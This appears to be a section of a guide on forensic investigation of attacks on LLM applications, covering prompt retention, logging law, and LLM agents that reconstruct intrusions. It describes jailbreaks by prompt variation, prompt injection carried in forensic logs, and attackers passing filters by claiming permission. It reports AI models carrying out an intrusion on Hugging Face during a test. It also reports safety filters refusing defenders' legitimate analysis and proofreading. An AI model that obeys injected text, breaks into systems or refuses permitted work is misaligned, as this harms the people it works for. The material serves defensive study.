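Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that detecting attacks spread over many requests requires keeping the prompts long enough to compare them. In one kind of jailbreak, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

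This is a good reason to keep prompts for a while, but it doesn't determine how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. If an attacker spread requests over three months, the earliest prompts would be deleted before the last ones arrived.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't accept the data retention requirement because they would have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts to add Anthropic as another company that stored their data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that even Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

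In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero retention on two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until the system was ready. An early version was due on 23 November. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the 30-day requirement remains, but customers can store the text in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored text from time to time. If it finds a possible attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer's alert includes details of the relevant text, which Anthropic can't read.

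OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem, unless the customer chooses to share more.

Both designs are better for a customer investigating an attack on itself, because the customer already has the text. But the customer has to staff the alert queue and protect the stored text from intruders. An attack spread across several companies will probably be harder to investigate, because the provider may receive similar alerts without being able to compare the prompts behind them.

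### How privacy slowed a diagnosis

Restrictions on reading prompts have slowed at least one investigation. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers, none caused by an attack, made some of Claude's answers worse. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month.

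Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives privacy as one reason the faults were hard to diagnose. Engineers had limited access to users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. The postmortem doesn't estimate how long this delayed them. Anthropic also blames its quality tests, which didn't detect the problem, and the overlap between the faults, which produced contradictory reports.

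Anthropic kept the privacy limits, promised better tools for studying user feedback, and asked users to submit more of it. Feedback helps investigators study bad answers, which users can see and have a reason to share, but it is less useful for attacks, which users are much less likely to report.

The case also shows why a customer may need the provider's records even when nobody has attacked the provider. A customer's trace from August 2025 could have contained the right model name and the exact prompt without showing that the request had gone to the wrong server.

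### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act includes duties to keep logs and report incidents. Most apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, so they wouldn't normally cover an email assistant.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider of the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
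| 26 | The organisation using the system must do the same, and must report a serious incident to the provider first and then to others, including the authorities |
| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases |

Article 73 requires companies to report a death within ten days, and a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, such as by retraining a faulty filter.

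These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers then agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, which kept the original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply. Since August 2025, a separate duty has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

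Even when the logging duties apply, they may not produce the records an investigator needs. Article 12 describes what the logs are for, but it lists required fields only for certain biometric systems. A company might therefore comply by logging times and verdicts but not the hostile text. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under a company's own control, so a customer with no access to its provider's records has no duty to keep them.

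Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws address catastrophic harm from the models themselves. Neither would cover a data leak like EchoLeak or require an ordinary company to keep its assistant's prompts.

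### Keeping less and still proving something

The simplest option for a company that doesn't want to keep every prompt indefinitely is to keep the full text for a short time and then delete it. This preserves everything an investigator needs, as long as someone notices the attack before the text is deleted. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that someone notices a successful attack.

| Full text kept for | Share of attacks noticed in time |
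|---|---|
| 30 days | 45% |
| 90 days | 84% |
| 180 days | 97% |

If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting an attack each day, keeping text for 30 days would be enough for 79% of attacks. A company with better monitoring can therefore keep less text.

Another option is redaction, replacing personal details with labels. If the label for an outside address stays the same across requests, an investigator can still see that the assistant wrote to an address it had never used before. They can also see which filters ran and in what order. But redaction can remove the details that made the attack work. If the model complied because a message seemed to come from the finance director, a replay with a label in place of the name might fail. The software that finds personal details also makes mistakes, so some private information will remain.

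A company can also replace the text with a hash, but an ordinary hash protects short values poorly. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses.

Keyed hashes are good for tracing a known text. If the company finds the hostile budget email in one mailbox six months later, it can compute the email's keyed hash and search old records for every request in which the assistant read the same email. The search would miss a copy with one word changed. If no copy of the email survives, the hashes can show that several requests contained the same text, but not what that text was.

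The last option is to keep everything but require approval to read it. Under its standard terms for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open retained conversations, and records each access in a log they can't alter. An investigator with approval can prove as much as one with unrestricted access, though more slowly. Approval can be hard to get, because the best evidence of an attack may be inside the conversation. Records outside the text can justify opening it. If the assistant wrote to an unknown address when the employee had asked only for a summary, that should be enough to open that one conversation.

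| What the company keeps | What an investigator can prove | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full text for a limited time | Everything, within that time | What the text was, after that |
| Redacted text | What happened and in what order | Whether a removed detail made the attack work |
| Keyed hashes | Where else a known text appeared | The content of a text with no surviving copy |
| Full text, readable on approval | Everything, once approved | Anything in conversations nobody has a reason to open |

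These options work better together. A company could keep scores, verdicts, tool names and keyed hashes for a year, and the full text for 30 days, readable only on approval. It could keep the full text of a request for a year if the assistant sent something outside the company while handling it. If someone noticed the budget email attack on day 60, the hostile email and the message to the stranger would still be available, but the text of most employees' ordinary questions would be gone. If an attack only changed a figure in a summary, its text would also be deleted after 30 days, because nothing was sent outside the company.

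## Using language models as investigators

Even when the records survive, there may be too many to read quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that left more than 17,000 recorded actions. At 30 seconds per action, one analyst would need about 140 hours to review them. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, used agents built on a language model to produce a timeline from the log within hours. It argues that defenders now need AI to keep pace with such attacks.

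Much of the evidence in an LLM application is in ordinary language, which simple searches handle badly. In the support-ticket case, a search for the false procedure's wording would miss the weekly report that paraphrased it, but a language model could recognise that both texts describe the same procedure.

### Summarising, proposing and confirming

A summary describes the events in a log, such as the support agent refunding $40, turning off the sharing notices and sending out a price list. A proposed path adds causes, such as ticket 4471 leading the agent to send the list. To confirm the path, an investigator must show that those causes are real, for instance by finding the outside address in the stored ticket and replaying the request without the false procedure.

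An analyst can check a summary by opening the log lines it cites. A false attack path is harder to spot because every event in it may have happened, and only the links between the events may be wrong. Yao and colleagues compared general-purpose agents with AgentTracer and found that the general-purpose agents often made such mistakes.

### CyberClear

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents propose paths for conventional intrusions, in which an attacker runs programs and changes files on a company's computers. Of its 450 cases, 318 contain a single attack step and 132 contain several. Each case comes with more than half a million characters of logs on average, and the agent gets no clue about where the attack began. It has to return a graph linking the programs, files, accounts and network connections involved.

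A language model then compared each graph with a reference and gave it scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the best average any system achieved on each measure.

| What the judge compared | Best score |
|---|---|
| Single actions: who did what to what | 0.89 |
| Which steps occurred, in any order | 0.77 |
| The overall story | 0.73 |
| The order and causes of the steps | 0.65 |
| Individual items, links and details | 0.61 |

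The agents were better at identifying events than at working out which events led to others. In one case, a Python program opened a command shell, which ran two commands. An agent system using GPT-5.6-Terra linked the first command to the second, although the shell had started each separately. An analyst who reads the support-ticket log as a timeline makes the same mistake.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the reference graphs from the attackers' logs, GPT-4o and human experts checked them, and GLM-5.2 did the judging. A model could lose points for describing an attack correctly in a way the judge didn't recognise.

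The team's own system, CyberProvenance, tests a proposed attack path by carrying it out. One agent reads the logs in pieces and drafts the path. Another looks up what each attack technique requires, such as a particular operating system or level of privilege. It then runs the technique on isolated machines while monitoring software records the effects. A checking agent keeps the steps that worked and fit the log, revises the rest and sends them back for another test.

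A successful test shows that a step was possible, but not that the attacker took it. It is also uncertain how much testing helps. CyberProvenance scored 0.005 to 0.06 higher, depending on the model, than AgentScope-V2, a general-purpose agent framework, on the order and causes of the steps, but the two systems also differ in ways other than testing.

### HunterAgent

HunterAgent, which also investigates conventional intrusions, checks a path against the surviving records instead of re-enacting it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HunterAgent*, designed it for attackers who delete or falsify logs and so leave gaps in the chain. It starts from an alert and a later event, and looks for a path between them:

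1. A language model reads the events around the alert, together with similar patterns from a library of known attacks, and proposes what happened next. It can describe an event but can't supply an identifier for it, such as a process number.
2. Ordinary code searches the surviving logs for a match. A network connection, for example, must have the same addresses and ports at about the same time. If the code finds a match, the step is verified.
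3. If there is no match, the step remains a guess and gets a cost. The cost is higher if the step resembles no known attack or if the time gap is unusual.
4. The search abandons a path when its guesses cost too much. If no path is left, it reports insufficient evidence.

A path may continue as long as

C ≤ B(1 + 0.25k),

where C is the total cost of its guesses, k is the number of guesses and B is a basic budget. To set B, the researchers removed known links from records of harmless activity and measured what it cost to reconstruct them. On their own test data, B was 3.7, so a path with two guesses could cost up to 5.55. Two guesses costing 2 each would pass, but two costing 3 each would not. Verified steps cost nothing.

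Zhao and colleagues tested HunterAgent on three public collections of attacks and on 40 attacks that red teams staged on 28 machines, with 30% of the log records suppressed. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 86.1% across the four collections. The table shows results for the 40 staged attacks. An impossible step is one that breaks the rules of the operating system, such as a program running before anything has written it to disk.

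| Method | Attack steps recovered | Reported steps that were correct | Paths with an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEUTH, which uses fixed rules | 18.5% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Unconstrained agent with search tools | 78.4% | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| HunterAgent, with the model reviewing its own proposals | 76.1% | 64.8% | 28.6% |
| HunterAgent | 82.7% | 91.3% | 6.4% |

This is the best evidence that confirmation needs a check outside the model. The version that reviewed its own work used the same model and library of attacks, yet more than a quarter of its paths contained something that could not have happened. The language model was still useful for proposing steps. When the researchers removed it and kept the checking code, the share of attack steps recovered fell from 82.7% to 48.6%.

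All these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably invent fewer impossible steps. But in the CyberClear results, 2026 models still often got causes wrong. A model can also describe only steps that the operating system allows and still identify the wrong event as the cause.

HunterAgent's ability to stop matters most when little evidence is left. With 70% of the records missing from one public collection, it recovered only 27% of the attack steps, but 84% of the steps it reported were correct. It ran out of budget in 96% of those investigations. Its final report separates verified steps from guesses, which it labels as leads.

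The checking code is only as reliable as the logs it searches. When the researchers added forged network records amounting to 5% of the total, the share of paths with an impossible step rose from 7% to about 15%. HunterAgent assumes that at least one relevant source of records has survived and that the attacker doesn't control it.

### Applying this to LLM applications

An investigator can separate proposing from checking in the same way for a prompt injection, although neither study involved one. A trace also contains identifiers, such as ticket numbers, hashes and the addresses in tool calls. In the support-ticket graph, code could check five of the 11 links by matching a ticket number, an order number, an amount, an address and a file name. It could not check the link from the ticket to the sharing notices, which has no value to match.

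The rules about what is impossible apply less well to LLM applications. An operating system can't run a program that doesn't exist yet, but a model could in principle have taken its instructions from any of the ten emails in its context. Matching identifiers can show that the hostile email reached the model before the tool call, but not that it caused the call.

That requires the investigator to replay the request with and without the email. The replay gives stronger evidence than CyberProvenance's tests because it uses the recorded text and the same application, while CyberProvenance runs standard versions of attack techniques on substitute machines.

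### Hostile text in the evidence

The log of a prompt injection contains the text that misled the first model, so an investigator who gives the log to a second model exposes that model to the same attack. A log file can therefore carry an indirect injection, just as an email can. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that the party under investigation controls much of the evidence and can use it to influence a model that reads it.

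CoSAI's steps for containing an incident include isolating systems. It makes sense to isolate the investigating model too, before it reads anything. It needs a read-only copy of the log, but not email, internet access or memory that carries over to other cases. If hostile text influences the model, the damage is then limited to a wrong report.

A wrong report can still do harm, especially if it leaves something out. Suppose the false procedure in ticket 4471 caused the investigating model to omit the price list from its account. A check like HunterAgent's would not detect the omission, because it tests only the steps that the model proposes. Ordinary code can detect it by listing every action that had an effect outside the company and flagging any that are missing from the account. In the support case, the code would flag the missing price list regardless of what was in the ticket.

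Code can't decide whether a statement in the evidence is true. If the ticket said the recipient was a partner entitled to the price list, someone would have to look up the partner or call them, using contact details from outside the ticket.

### When the model refuses

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in to its systems with leading commercial models, which it doesn't name. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Running it on its own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

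The blocks were false positives, which are hard to avoid when a filter reads only the text, because an investigator pastes in the same commands that an attacker would. Vassilev's bank-encryption example shows the same difficulty.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. It had run the test without the classifiers that normally stop high-risk activity, so the attacking models did not face the kind of filter that hindered the defenders.

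OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Such a programme provides the missing information about who is asking, but it came late for Hugging Face, since by OpenAI's account the reconstruction was already under way when the two companies made contact. In its statement, OpenAI announced no change for customers outside the programme, and it is unclear whether other providers have since made access easier for defenders.

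Simon Willison thinks restrictions like these may make people less safe. He writes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) that Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the attack and passed him to a less capable model. His complaint is reasonable, but loosening the filters for everyone would also help attackers. Talos found that many of them already get through by claiming to have permission. Checking defenders' identities in advance seems a better remedy.

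Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The advice is sensible even for a company with trusted access, because the provider's service may be unavailable or the evidence may be too sensitive to send out.

A partial refusal can be worse than a complete one. Suppose an investigator splits 17,000 actions into 170 batches and the provider blocks nine of them. The timeline would lack about 5% of the log, and the missing batches would probably be the ones with exploit code, which include some of the most important actions. The investigator should record whether each batch received an answer and which model gave it, since a service may switch models, as one did for Willison.

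### Dividing the work

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its agents' analysis, so the several days saved are evidence of speed, not accuracy. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later finding that the intruders accessed only five datasets of customer content. Checking a finding like that takes more than one set of records, because a log of the attacker's actions can show that an agent tried to use a credential, but investigators may need the platform's own log to see whether it worked.

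Answering some questions required another company's records. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs which model had attacked it, but OpenAI could identify the model from its own records. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

Urgent repairs shouldn't depend on a model's account of the attack. A co-author of a post-mortem on the break-in, writing for the security training organisation SANS, prefers rebuilding systems from known-good copies to relying on a "possibly hallucinated attack path". Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing credentials beyond those it knew the attacker had taken. This wider replacement might disable a stolen credential that its agents had overlooked. But rebuilding a machine doesn't show what the attacker copied from it, so the company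 still needed the reconstruction of the attack to know whom to notify.

For an attack on an LLM application, this evidence supports the following division of labour.

| Work | Who or what should do it |
|---|---|
| Read the whole log and draft a timeline that cites line numbers | Model |
| Propose several paths, including one with no attacker | Model |
| Check that the cited lines exist and that their values, times and hashes match | Ordinary code |
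| List outside effects and unanswered batches that the timeline leaves out | Ordinary code |
| Choose which text or setting to change in a replay | Person, with suggestions from the model |
| Run the replays and count the results | Ordinary code |
| Decide whether a text was hostile and whom to notify | Person |

The analyst should see the unverified links first, with the original log lines beside them. In the support case, these would include the claim that the ticket led the agent to turn off the notices. To check that claim, the analyst reads one paragraph of the ticket and requests a set of replays with that paragraph removed, which takes far less of their time than reading the whole log.
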